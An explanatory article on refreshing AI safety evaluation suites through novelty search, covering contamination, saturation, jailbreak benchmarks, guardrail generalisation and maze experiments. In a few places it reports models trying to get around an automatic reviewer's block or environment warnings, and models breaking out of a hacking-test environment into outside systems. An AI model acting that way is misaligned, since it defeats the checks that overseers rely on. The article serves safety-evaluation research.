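# Novelty search for refreshing AI safety evaluation suites

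## What problem is novelty search meant to solve in safety testing?

A test of AI models loses value as the models, and the people who train them, become familiar with it. Novelty search is meant to address this problem. It comes from evolutionary computation, which looks for solutions by repeated variation and selection. Novelty search keeps the candidates that behave least like anything it has found before, whereas most evolutionary methods keep those that come closest to a goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made the best-known case for it in 2011, and researchers have since applied the idea to testing AI models.

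An evaluation suite is a set of test prompts or scenarios with a rule for grading a model's responses. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes published safety benchmarks as curated datasets plus scoring metrics for situations that carry some risk.

A safety evaluation suite might include a prompt that asks a chatbot for a doctor's sick note with a real clinic's name at the top and last Monday's date, and says the note is a prop for a school play. Writing a convincing note would help with a small forgery, so the developer wants the chatbot to decline, perhaps offering a note from an obviously made-up clinic instead. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, marks the response safe or unsafe. If the suite holds 200 adversarial prompts like this one, written to elicit responses the model should not give, and the judge marks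 14 responses unsafe, the attack success rate is 14 out of 200, or 7%.

That figure depends on the judge and the prompts as well as the model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open-weight models. For one category of attack, the mean success rate was 96.0% when the judge matched keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged the responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier study that reported its highest success rate, over 80%, for prompts about political activities, arguing that many of these "harmful" prompts were not harmful at all. When a suite's prompts change, a change in the success rate may therefore come from the new prompts rather than the model.

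### How a fixed suite loses its value

A static benchmark keeps the same items from one model generation to the next, so anyone can compare two models that answered the same 200 prompts. But the items are public, and developers train models on public text. This can lead to contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary benchmark of software flaws released in 2024. By 2026, programmers have patched most of the flaws and published write-ups of them, so a newly trained agent scores much higher by remembering the fixes. The benchmark also contains none of the kinds of flaw that have since become common.

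The wider problem is overfitting. A model overfits a suite when it does well on the particular items without having the general ability or disposition they were meant to measure. For example, a chatbot might learn to refuse any request that mentions a sick note but still forge a landlord's reference.

Saturation is a different condition: the suite no longer separates the models it is used to compare. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its estimated standard error:

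R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

Here n is the number of items. The square root keeps very large benchmarks from looking more precise than they are. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. On a 400-item suite where the best model responds safely 98% of the time and the fifth best 96%, the index is about 0.87, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If those scores were 90% and 60%, the index would be below 0.01. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top scores are also near the highest level yet observed. If the top models cluster at a lower level, they call it stagnated.

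Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks examined in one study were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test data private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence for this is weak.

Safety suites also become saturated. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing report that accompanied the model, that its standard set of requests for forbidden content "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental change. It had built a harder set and planned to stop publishing the old one. Thirteen months later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was retiring two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. The new model already scored 99.99% on one of the newer tests that remained.

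Refreshing an evaluation suite means retiring some items and adding new ones. Developers already do this, but they don't agree much on how. Li and colleagues point out that software libraries have version numbers and deprecation notices, while there is no comparable way to signal that a benchmark is no longer useful. There are also no settled norms for when to revise a benchmark, and no agreement on what should replace the retired items. Novelty search might offer a way to choose the replacements.

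### What virus scanners do with known patterns

Computer security has had a similar problem for decades. Purdue University's *Malware Defense & Intrusion Detection* lecture explains that antivirus software mostly works by searching files for known patterns of data from malicious programs. The vendor has to keep adding to its list of these patterns, called signatures. Designers borrowed the technique for intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for signs of attack.

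NIST, the US standards agency, defines a signature as "a pattern that corresponds to a known threat" in its 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. The guide's example is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called "freepics.exe". A detector that searches for this filename will catch every copy of the message, but if the sender renames the attachment "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches.

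NIST's 2001 guide *Intrusion Detection Systems* says that signature detectors catch attacks without an overwhelming number of false alarms and quickly identify the tool an attacker used. They limit false alarms, or false positives (harmless activity flagged as malicious), by matching narrow patterns. But narrow patterns also lead to more false negatives (malicious activity that goes undetected), because they miss both new attacks and many variants of old ones.

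Anomaly detection instead builds a profile of normal activity, for instance that email takes up 13% of a network's traffic during working hours, and then flags large departures from it. It needs no prior knowledge of an attack, so it can catch new ones. But much unusual activity is innocent. NIST gives the example of a monthly maintenance job that moves large files. If the job did not run while the system was building its profile, its next run will probably set off an alarm. Analysts also find it hard to work out why such a system raised a given alarm. Many vendors now combine the two methods, according to TechTarget's *Which is better*.

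### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm begins with a population of candidates. For a safety suite, these could be fifty prompts, including the sick-note request. The algorithm then produces variations, perhaps by changing who is asking, which document they want or what excuse they offer. It scores every candidate, then performs selection, discarding the low scorers and keeping the rest as the population for the next round. After many rounds, the population can look nothing like the original prompts.

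A fitness function computes the score, and selection depends only on that score, so the designer sets the goal of the search by choosing the function. The obvious choice for a safety tester is to reward prompts that make the model fail. *NAAMSE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, uses the tested model's responses as its fitness signal to find weaknesses that fixed tests miss.

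Objective-only selection, which keeps candidates solely for progress towards such a goal, tends to reduce variety. Suppose the school-play excuse works. Its variants score well, then their variants do, and before long the population may consist of fifty versions of one excuse. All fifty succeed, so the attack success rate looks alarming, even though the search has found only one way to get past the model. If the developer then trains the model to recognise that excuse, the whole set could become useless.

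Novelty search changes the fitness function to score each candidate by how much its behavior differs from that of earlier candidates stored in an archive. A fifty-first version of the school-play excuse would score close to zero however reliably it worked, while a prompt that led the model into another kind of failure would score well even if it worked only occasionally. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025), which applies the method to image generation, describes the benefit as escape from premature convergence, in which a search settles on the first decent answer.

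Novelty search would refresh a safety suite by choosing new items that behave differently from the existing ones, so that a model cannot pass by learning a fixed set. The closest published statement of this proposal is *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026), which treats a machine-generated suite as the archive of a search for diversity. Yadav distinguishes between searching for inputs that break a fixed model and building a suite that will detect changes in the system under test. A suite for successive model generations has to do the latter. However, the paper does not carry out the full proposal. Its suites test airline and retail agents for faults that Yadav introduced on purpose, and a generator filled in a grid of scenarios once, with no evolving population.

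Novelty is one of several possible rules for choosing test items. OpenAI built its harder safety set around cases that its existing models handled badly. *SSP-Bench* (2026) mainly favours items that spread models' scores apart. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* recommends a basket of tasks, similar to a consumer price index, that changes as real systems and threats change. Each of these rules would produce a refreshed suite, but unlike novelty search, none of them directly penalises a new item for testing the same thing as an old one.

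### How far the comparison goes

In the comparison with virus scanning, the suite corresponds to the signature list, since both record known problems. Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, report that safety benchmarks concentrate on known risks and neglect less predictable harms, and a signature list has much the same weakness. The model under test corresponds to the malware because it adapts, as malware does when its author alters it to get past a scanner.

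Malware and overfitted models adapt differently, though. Malware evades detection by no longer matching the stored pattern. An overfitted model passes the tests because it has learned to recognize some fixed feature of them, such as the words "sick note", and behaves properly whenever that feature appears. In effect, it has become a signature detector, with the suite's regularities as its signatures. Signature detectors tend to miss variants, which is a reason to think unfamiliar items would expose the model.

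Developers can overfit a model to a safety test without meaning to. People who write malware want to evade the scanner, but most AI developers are not trying to evade safety tests, and one who trains a model to refuse forgeries generally wants it to refuse them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests that results become fragile when developers repeatedly use a benchmark to choose between models, since the choice can favour whichever model best exploits the gap between the test and what it was meant to measure. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about selection and doesn't claim that every rise in a score has this cause. Incentives may add some pressure. One of the five benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as public relations.

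A scanner's vendor adds signatures for threats that have turned up somewhere, whereas novelty search adds an item because it is different, whether or not any user would ever send it. A string of nonsense is also unlike everything in the archive, so novelty search has the same false-alarm problem as anomaly detection. Designers can require candidates to meet a minimal criterion before their novelty counts, but somebody has to choose that criterion.

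The comparison with malware is weakest over what passing a test means. Malware that slips past a scanner is still malware, whereas a model that passes a safety suite may have either learned the suite or become safer. Akhtar and colleagues similarly say that saturation is not always bad, because if the benchmark was valid, the models may have solved the task.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The company built one test after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have memorised the items. The test begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked one of the model's actions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. A similar test, also built after training, used warnings from the computing environment, and the rate of circumvention fell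 from 64% for Sol to 19% for Astra. Astra's training may well have included related situations, but memorising a fixed list of test items cannot explain these gains.

Unfamiliar items help distinguish the two explanations. A chatbot that has learned only to refuse to forge sick notes will still forge a landlord's reference, while one that has learned not to forge documents will decline both requests. Both results are equally informative, but a search that rewarded only failures would discard the item if the chatbot declined.

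## How does a fixed safety suite become something a model can overfit?

The most obvious way to overfit a model to a suite is to train it on the suite's prompts, and training on close variants can have a similar effect. A developer who does neither can still overfit by testing many versions of a model on one suite and releasing the version with the best score. A model can also learn that certain words usually mark a harmful request, and then pass tests it has never seen. New prompts do not necessarily fix all of these problems.

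### Test items and their near-copies in training data

Developers usually try to filter published test items out of their training data, but the filters miss some. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. One of the datasets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

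Near-copies are harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. Using a language model to check the most likely matches, they found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the site CodeForces. They then ran several developers' published filters on these duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

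To measure the effect on scores, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them barely changed the score. A related benchmark showed no gain either, but Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The effect was smaller on ZebraLogic, where training on exact copies of one half raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the other.

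These tests used a lot of duplicates, so the team also mixed duplicates into other training data at the rate they had estimated for Olmo's own data, about 4 items in 10,000. Scores on the MuSR items without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points.

This is a problem for refreshing a suite by writing more items to the same recipe. The model had not trained on copies of the MuSR items in the second half, but its score on them still rose. If refusals work the same way, a chatbot trained on half of a set of sick-note prompts will do better on the other half, but may do no better on prompts about landlords' references.

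Spiesberger and colleagues tested reasoning and programming, so it is unclear how far their result carries over to safety. Safety suites do seem to contain many near-copies. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared two safety datasets with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found considerably more duplication in the safety datasets at most similarity thresholds. Many of the safety items test the same harmful intent in almost the same context.

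### Choosing between versions by their scores

Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a chatbot, and each would respond safely to 90% of all the prompts that a 200-item suite is meant to represent. Luck will spread their scores on the suite, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points. The best of the twenty will typically score about 94%. If the developer releases that version, its published score will be 94%, but on 200 fresh prompts of the same kind it will probably score about 90%. No version has trained on a single test item. (The calculation treats the twenty scores as independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the inflation smaller.)

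The inflation can be much larger when the developer uses each result to decide what to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates this. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. Their imaginary analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label, used a holdout set (data kept back for testing) to confirm them, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy on that same holdout set was over 63%.

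*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyzes how the error in leaderboard scores grows when teams in machine-learning competitions repeatedly submit predictions and see their results. With n test items and k submissions fixed in advance, the error grows roughly as √(log k / n). A competitor who uses the feedback to exploit the leaderboard can raise the error to at least the order of √(k / n). Going from 20 submissions to 2,000 multiplies the first rate by about 1.6 and the second by 10.

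Both papers propose ways to keep using the same test data by revealing less information about it. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close; otherwise the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. Either method could protect a safety suite from this kind of selection if someone other than the developer controls access to the suite, since a developer with its own copy can rerun the test.

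These are worst cases, and real developers may overfit far less. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition on the site Kaggle and found little overfitting. The top entries' errors were slightly larger on the public leaderboard than on the hidden data, but the difference was within the range of chance. They suggest that competitors who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are, in effect, already following the Ladder. Repeated use of a suite is therefore a reason to check a model's score on fresh prompts, but it is not in itself evidence that the score is inflated.

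### Words that mark a prompt as harmful

Most safety suites contain patterns that a model can learn. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 as testing predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as fixed adversarial prompts. Only 33 looked for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipated.

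A model can often recognize safety prompts by their wording too. *Intent Laundering* counted the words in safety datasets and found unusually many of what it calls "triggering cues", such as the word "steal" and phrases that openly state a malicious purpose. People who want to misuse a model have good reason to avoid such language. A model could do well on these datasets by refusing whenever the cues appear, but it would then fail to refuse a politely worded request for the same thing.

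There is some evidence that safety training produces this kind of shortcut. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) took harmless prompts that contained words associated with attacks and deleted only those words. Models trained to detect attacks then refused the prompts far less often, so the words must have caused many of the refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines a related shortcut in models that judge responses, where a stock refusal phrase can make a harmful response pass as harmless.

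A suite made up only of adversarial prompts cannot detect a shortcut like this, because refusing whenever a cue appears is always the right response. The suite also needs harmless prompts that contain the cues, such as a shopkeeper asking how to stop people stealing, and harmful prompts without them. A model might also learn subtler signs that it is being tested, which would be a more serious problem.

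### Ten guardrail models on unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared how ten guardrail models performed on published and unpublished prompts. Guardrail models are classifiers that screen prompts before a chatbot answers them. In this study, they had to block harmful prompts and let benign ones through. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new.

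Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its score fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young reports that all ten models did worse on the new prompts, though the results table lists only nine. Young says the pattern is consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly through contamination, and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

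The raw gaps are misleading, however, because the two sets contain different proportions of benign prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that had learned nothing about either set and let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of more than 30 points.

Young's totals allow an estimate of each model's accuracy on harmful prompts alone. The estimates below are ranges because the paper does not report how many of the ten new benign prompts each model judged correctly.

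| Model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after this correction, as does most of WildGuard's, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's does not. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points overall, yet it flagged about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public set and the new one. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalised well only in that it was equally mediocre on both sets. It classified about half the harmful prompts correctly, misjudged about a third of the benign ones, and answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses.

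The paper's listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than its stated total, and the surplus is among the benign prompts. The estimates above use the stated totals, which match the accuracy figures.

Qwen3Guard's fall may not show overfitting, because the new prompts were also subtler. Many of them put the request in a plausible professional setting, such as corporate security or academic research, while JailbreakBench, the best-known public benchmark in the study, consists mostly of outright requests for harmful things. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that the study expected to succeed. Some of the labels are also debatable. One example of a new prompt is a general question about defences against social engineering, which many developers would want a model to answer.

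Difficulty seems to matter a great deal, even among public prompts. Averaged over all ten models, the error rate ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across JailbreakBench's categories, but it was 56.9% on a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023. Those jailbreaks had been circulating for years, so the models should have handled them well if exposure alone made prompts easy.

By contrast, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did no worse on the new harmful prompts than on the old ones. This is only weak evidence that Qwen3Guard overfit, because Granite is so poor at separating harmful prompts from benign ones that it may be insensitive to how subtle a prompt is.

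Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination, and that a change in the kind of prompt could explain the gap. I think the study does show that a high score on public prompts is a poor guide to performance on subtler ones, but it leaves open how much of the gap comes from overfitting. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, far too small to account for the drop in Qwen3Guard's score.

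### What keeping a suite private prevents

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping test items private, the usual remedy for contamination, stops only one of five kinds. The paper classifies each kind by the remedy that fails against it.

| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy that fails | Remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | None listed | Keeping the items private |
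| Derivative | The document the item was written from | Keeping the items private | Tracking sources, or writing items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks the model to predict | Tracking sources | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | Writing new items after training ended | Altering items in ways that should not matter, or generating fresh ones |
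| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Every remedy applied to training data | Isolating the model and reviewing what it did |

Derivative and temporal contamination matter most when the answer is a fact that a model could look up or remember. They matter less for refusal tests, where the hard part is recognising the request. Distributional contamination is the main worry for those tests, and Angulo and colleagues place Spiesberger's results under this heading. Acquired contamination affects tests of agents, which may find answers in leftover files or on the web. Isolating the test environment can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a test of hacking ability broke out and into outside systems.

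The classification does not cover choosing between model versions by score, and it is hard to apply. Two outside coders used it on published evaluations, and their agreement beyond chance was low, with a median of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They often disagreed about whether a category applied. None of the 38 documents in the final analysis addressed all five types.

The saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues also casts some doubt on keeping benchmarks private as a general remedy, since the few private benchmarks it covered were about as saturated as the public ones. However, their count of 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation depends on the settings. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

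The saturated share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age seems a plausible cause of saturation because an old benchmark has had longer to leak and developers have had longer to optimise against it. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index itself depends on size. More items mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. These results do not separate overfitting from real progress, because both can bring the top scores together.

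In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) use BenchRisk to rate benchmarks on the precautions their makers have taken. One of its five scores is for longevity. Experts estimate how severe each possible failure would be and how much each precaution reduces the risk. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can select model versions by score. Experts rate the severity of this failure at 0.8 and estimate that restricting access makes it 70% less likely. A benchmark that restricts access therefore earns about 0.6 points, before the total is converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

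Most of the 26 benchmarks scored very low on longevity, and the median of the rounded scores is 5.5. Several well-known tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness scored 0. The highest score, 75, went to AILuminate, a privately run safety benchmark that holds prompts in reserve for rotation. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs AILuminate, cites these results and gives the median as 5. BenchRisk and AILuminate share an author.

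The longevity score measures precautions, so a low score does not mean a benchmark has already failed. McGregor and colleagues tried to check the score against how quickly models had improved on each benchmark, but only seven benchmarks had suitable data, which was too few to draw a conclusion. The score also gives heavy credit for confidentiality, but Akhtar and colleagues could not detect a benefit from it in their small sample of private benchmarks.

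### Telling overfitting from real improvement

As Young's study shows, a model may score lower on new prompts either because it overfit the original suite or because the new prompts are harder. One way to separate the two explanations is to run both sets on an older model that finished training before the original suite existed. Suppose the older model responds safely to 70% of the original prompts and 60% of the new ones, while the latest model scores 95% on the originals. If the latest model scores 85% on the new prompts, it has kept its 25-point lead, and the new prompts are harder. If it scores 62%, its lead has shrunk to 2 points, and nearly all of its apparent improvement was specific to the original suite.

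The comparison needs a reasonably capable older model. A model that refuses at random will score the same on easy and hard prompts, so its scores can't show a difference in difficulty. Percentage-point differences are also hard to interpret when a model scores close to 0% or 100%.

Another check is to test the same disposition in a different setting, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with their related benchmarks. If a chatbot's gains on sick notes do not extend to landlords' references, it has probably learned something too narrow from the suite. This check works only if the model could improve on the related test, and the comparison for MuSR was weak on this point.

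Testers can also alter the original items without changing whether the model should comply. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring anything, then reporting the original and altered scores with their margins of error. They treat a difference larger than chance as evidence, but not proof, of distributional contamination. To check whether a model relies on trigger words, testers should remove those words from harmful prompts and add them to harmless ones. A model that has learned to recognise harm should still refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones.

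Young also varied the template of instructions around each prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point across seven templates, even though it fell by 57.2 points on the new prompts. Stability under one kind of change therefore does not guarantee stability under another.

The developer can catch inflation from choosing the best of many versions without any of these checks, by setting aside a second batch of prompts from the same source and scoring only the chosen version on it, once. In the example of the twenty chatbots, the score would drop from about 94% to about 90%.

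Novelty search makes the comparison with an older model more important, because prompts chosen to elicit new behaviour are likely to differ from the old ones in difficulty as well as in kind. If a developer replaced half a suite this way and the score fell by 20 points, they could not tell from the drop alone whether the model had overfitted the replaced prompts or the new prompts were harder.

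## How do novelty search and quality-diversity methods work?

Novelty search came out of research on evolving robot controllers, where searches that aimed directly at a goal often got stuck. Quality-diversity methods, which developed from it, also look for many different candidates, but each candidate has to be good compared with others of its kind. Most of the evidence on how these methods behave comes from simulated robots, often in mazes, where it is easy to see which places a search has missed.

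### Why aiming at a goal can fail

A fitness function that rewards closeness to a goal works well if each step towards the goal also raises the score. But reaching the goal often requires steps that lower the score. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like the way out but doesn't free them, and you have to push them together first.

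The same thing can happen in a maze if the goal is just behind a wall and the only way round starts on the far side of the maze. A robot that drives into the dead end by the wall finishes near the goal and scores well. A robot that has found the start of the long way round finishes far from the goal, so selection discards it. The next generation descends from the robots in the dead end, and small changes only leave them a little further from the goal. The discarded robot was what Lehman and Stanley call a stepping stone, a candidate that leads to the goal without resembling it.

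They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Under this definition, a designer may discover that a goal is deceptive only after a search for it has failed. For a safety tester, a dead end might be an excuse that gets a chatbot to write most of a fake sick note but never the clinic's name. Variants of that excuse would outscore an approach that gets nothing at first but could develop into one that works.

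Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, studied deception using Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, and other users can breed the results further. One line of descent passed through pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish before reaching a skull after 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley took six pictures bred on the site and reran the site's algorithm, rewarding similarity to the chosen picture. The algorithm needed much larger networks than the originals to reproduce the simpler pictures, and it failed to reproduce the more complex ones.

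The algorithm had already produced these pictures once, so Woolley and Stanley blame the goal for the failure. But the comparison is a little unfair, because they chose the pictures after users had found them. A second group of users with no goal might never breed that skull either. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that an early picture's similarity to a skull is a poor guide to whether it will lead to one.

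### Scoring candidates by novelty

To use novelty search, a designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, which is the set of numbers or labels that stand for what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, this could be the coordinates of the place where it stops. Two robots with very different controllers then count as the same if they stop in the same place. The designer also needs a way to measure the distance between two descriptors. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

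1. Create new candidates by varying members of the population.
2. Run each new candidate and record its descriptor.
3. Find its k nearest neighbours, meaning the k most similar behaviours in the current population and the archive.
4. Average the distances to those neighbours. This average is the candidate's sparseness, which serves as its novelty score.
5. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
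6. Select the highest-scoring candidates as parents of the next generation.

If μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of candidate x, its sparseness is:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

The threshold for entering the archive rises by a fixed percentage if too many candidates have entered recently and falls if too few have. The goal plays no part in selection, but someone still has to check whether any candidate has reached it to know when to stop.

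For a small example, take k = 2 and use squared distances, as Lehman and Stanley did in their mazes. The archive holds four end points, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (8,8), and the goal is at (2,2). Two new robots stop at (1,1) and (6,2). (The example leaves out the rest of the population, which would also supply neighbours.)

| Compared with | Robot at (1,1) | Robot at (6,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | 40 |
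| (1,0) | 1 | 29 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 37 |
| (8,8) | 98 | 40 |
| Novelty (mean of the two smallest) | 1 | 33 |
| Squared distance to the goal | 2 | 16 |

An objective-only search would keep the robot that stopped at (1,1) because it is closer to the goal. Novelty search would keep the one that stopped at (6,2) because earlier robots had already stopped all around (1,1).

Scores in a region fall as the search adds more endpoints from that region to the archive. A robot stopping at (6,3) would score 31.5 before the neighboring point (6,2) enters the archive, and 15 afterwards. If (6,3) enters the archive too, a third robot stopping at (6,4) would score only 2.5.

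### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot controlled by a small neural network. The network received readings from six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. An algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually enlarges them, evolved the controllers under three scoring rules. The first rewarded finishing close to the goal, the second rewarded a novel finishing position, and the third assigned random scores. All other settings were the same.

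Each rule was run 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, the search had to go through much lower-scoring areas to reach the goal.

| Scoring rule | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
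| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. (The paper first reports three successes for the objective-only search and later reports four, but the conclusion is the same either way.) NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition, so keeping the networks varied was not enough to escape the dead ends, and the search also needed to reward variety in what the robots did.

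Novelty search also did better at a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers averaged 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance walked. Novelty search rewarded new ways of falling over, and some of these falls may have contained the beginnings of a stride that the distance-based search would have discarded.

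Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding from these results that novelty search is generally better. The maze's walls helped a great deal by limiting the places where a robot could stop, so a search for new ones was bound to get near the goal eventually. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. The objective-only search solved it in 2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

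In the earlier example, with the same four end points in the archive, a robot that leaves the maze and stops at (30,30) has a novelty score of 1,354.5, against 33 for the robot at (6,2). It gets the higher score without having learned anything about mazes. A search for test items could go wrong in the same way, by rewarding nonsense prompts for their novelty.

### Choosing what counts as different

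A descriptor determines which differences count as novel, so a poor choice can ruin the search. When Lehman and Stanley used closeness to the goal as the descriptor, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots that stopped at the same distance from the goal but on opposite sides of it counted as identical, so the search lost stepping stones.

Novelty search can still work when it merges similar behaviours. Lehman and Stanley also divided the maze into grids and treated robots that stopped in the same square as behaving identically. With just 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as the original but still solved the maze reliably. Novelty search also performed about as well as the original with a more detailed descriptor of 400 numbers, which recorded a robot's position 200 times during its run.

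*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) shows more clearly why the choice of descriptor matters. The search had to move a point from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner, which took 63,440 evaluations on average. Kistemaker and Whiteson then changed the descriptor to treat each position as identical to its mirror image across the diagonal from start to goal. The average fell to 27,427 because the search no longer explored both positions in each mirrored pair, which are equally promising in this task.

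With the other diagonal, only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal within two million evaluations. This descriptor distinguished exactly as many behaviours as the successful one, but it paired the starting corner with the goal. A candidate at the goal therefore looked like one from the very beginning of the search.

Irrelevant details also slowed the search. Kistemaker and Whiteson gave each candidate three extra points that had no effect on the task. When the descriptor included two of these, 21 of 70 runs failed, and when it included all three, 29 failed. The result with 400 numbers is consistent with this, because Kistemaker and Whiteson found that a robot's successive positions were strongly correlated in the hard maze, so the extra numbers added few new behaviours to explore.

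Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that descriptors should group candidates whose descendants have similar chances of success. Designers usually can't calculate those chances without first solving the problem, and even experienced designers may guess wrong. In a third maze, shaped like a star, recording eight positions worked much better than recording only the last, and Kistemaker and Whiteson could only speculate about why.

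The theoretical paper *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticizes novelty search because a practitioner chooses the descriptor, so the diversity achieved depends on that person's beliefs. A claim to have found varied tests for a safety suite is therefore only as good as the descriptor used.

### How much the other settings matter

A designer also has to set k, the size and contents of the archive, and how much each new candidate differs from its parent. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) compared these settings in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, running each combination 30 times on each of six mazes. They measured how often the search reached the goal and how evenly it explored the maze.

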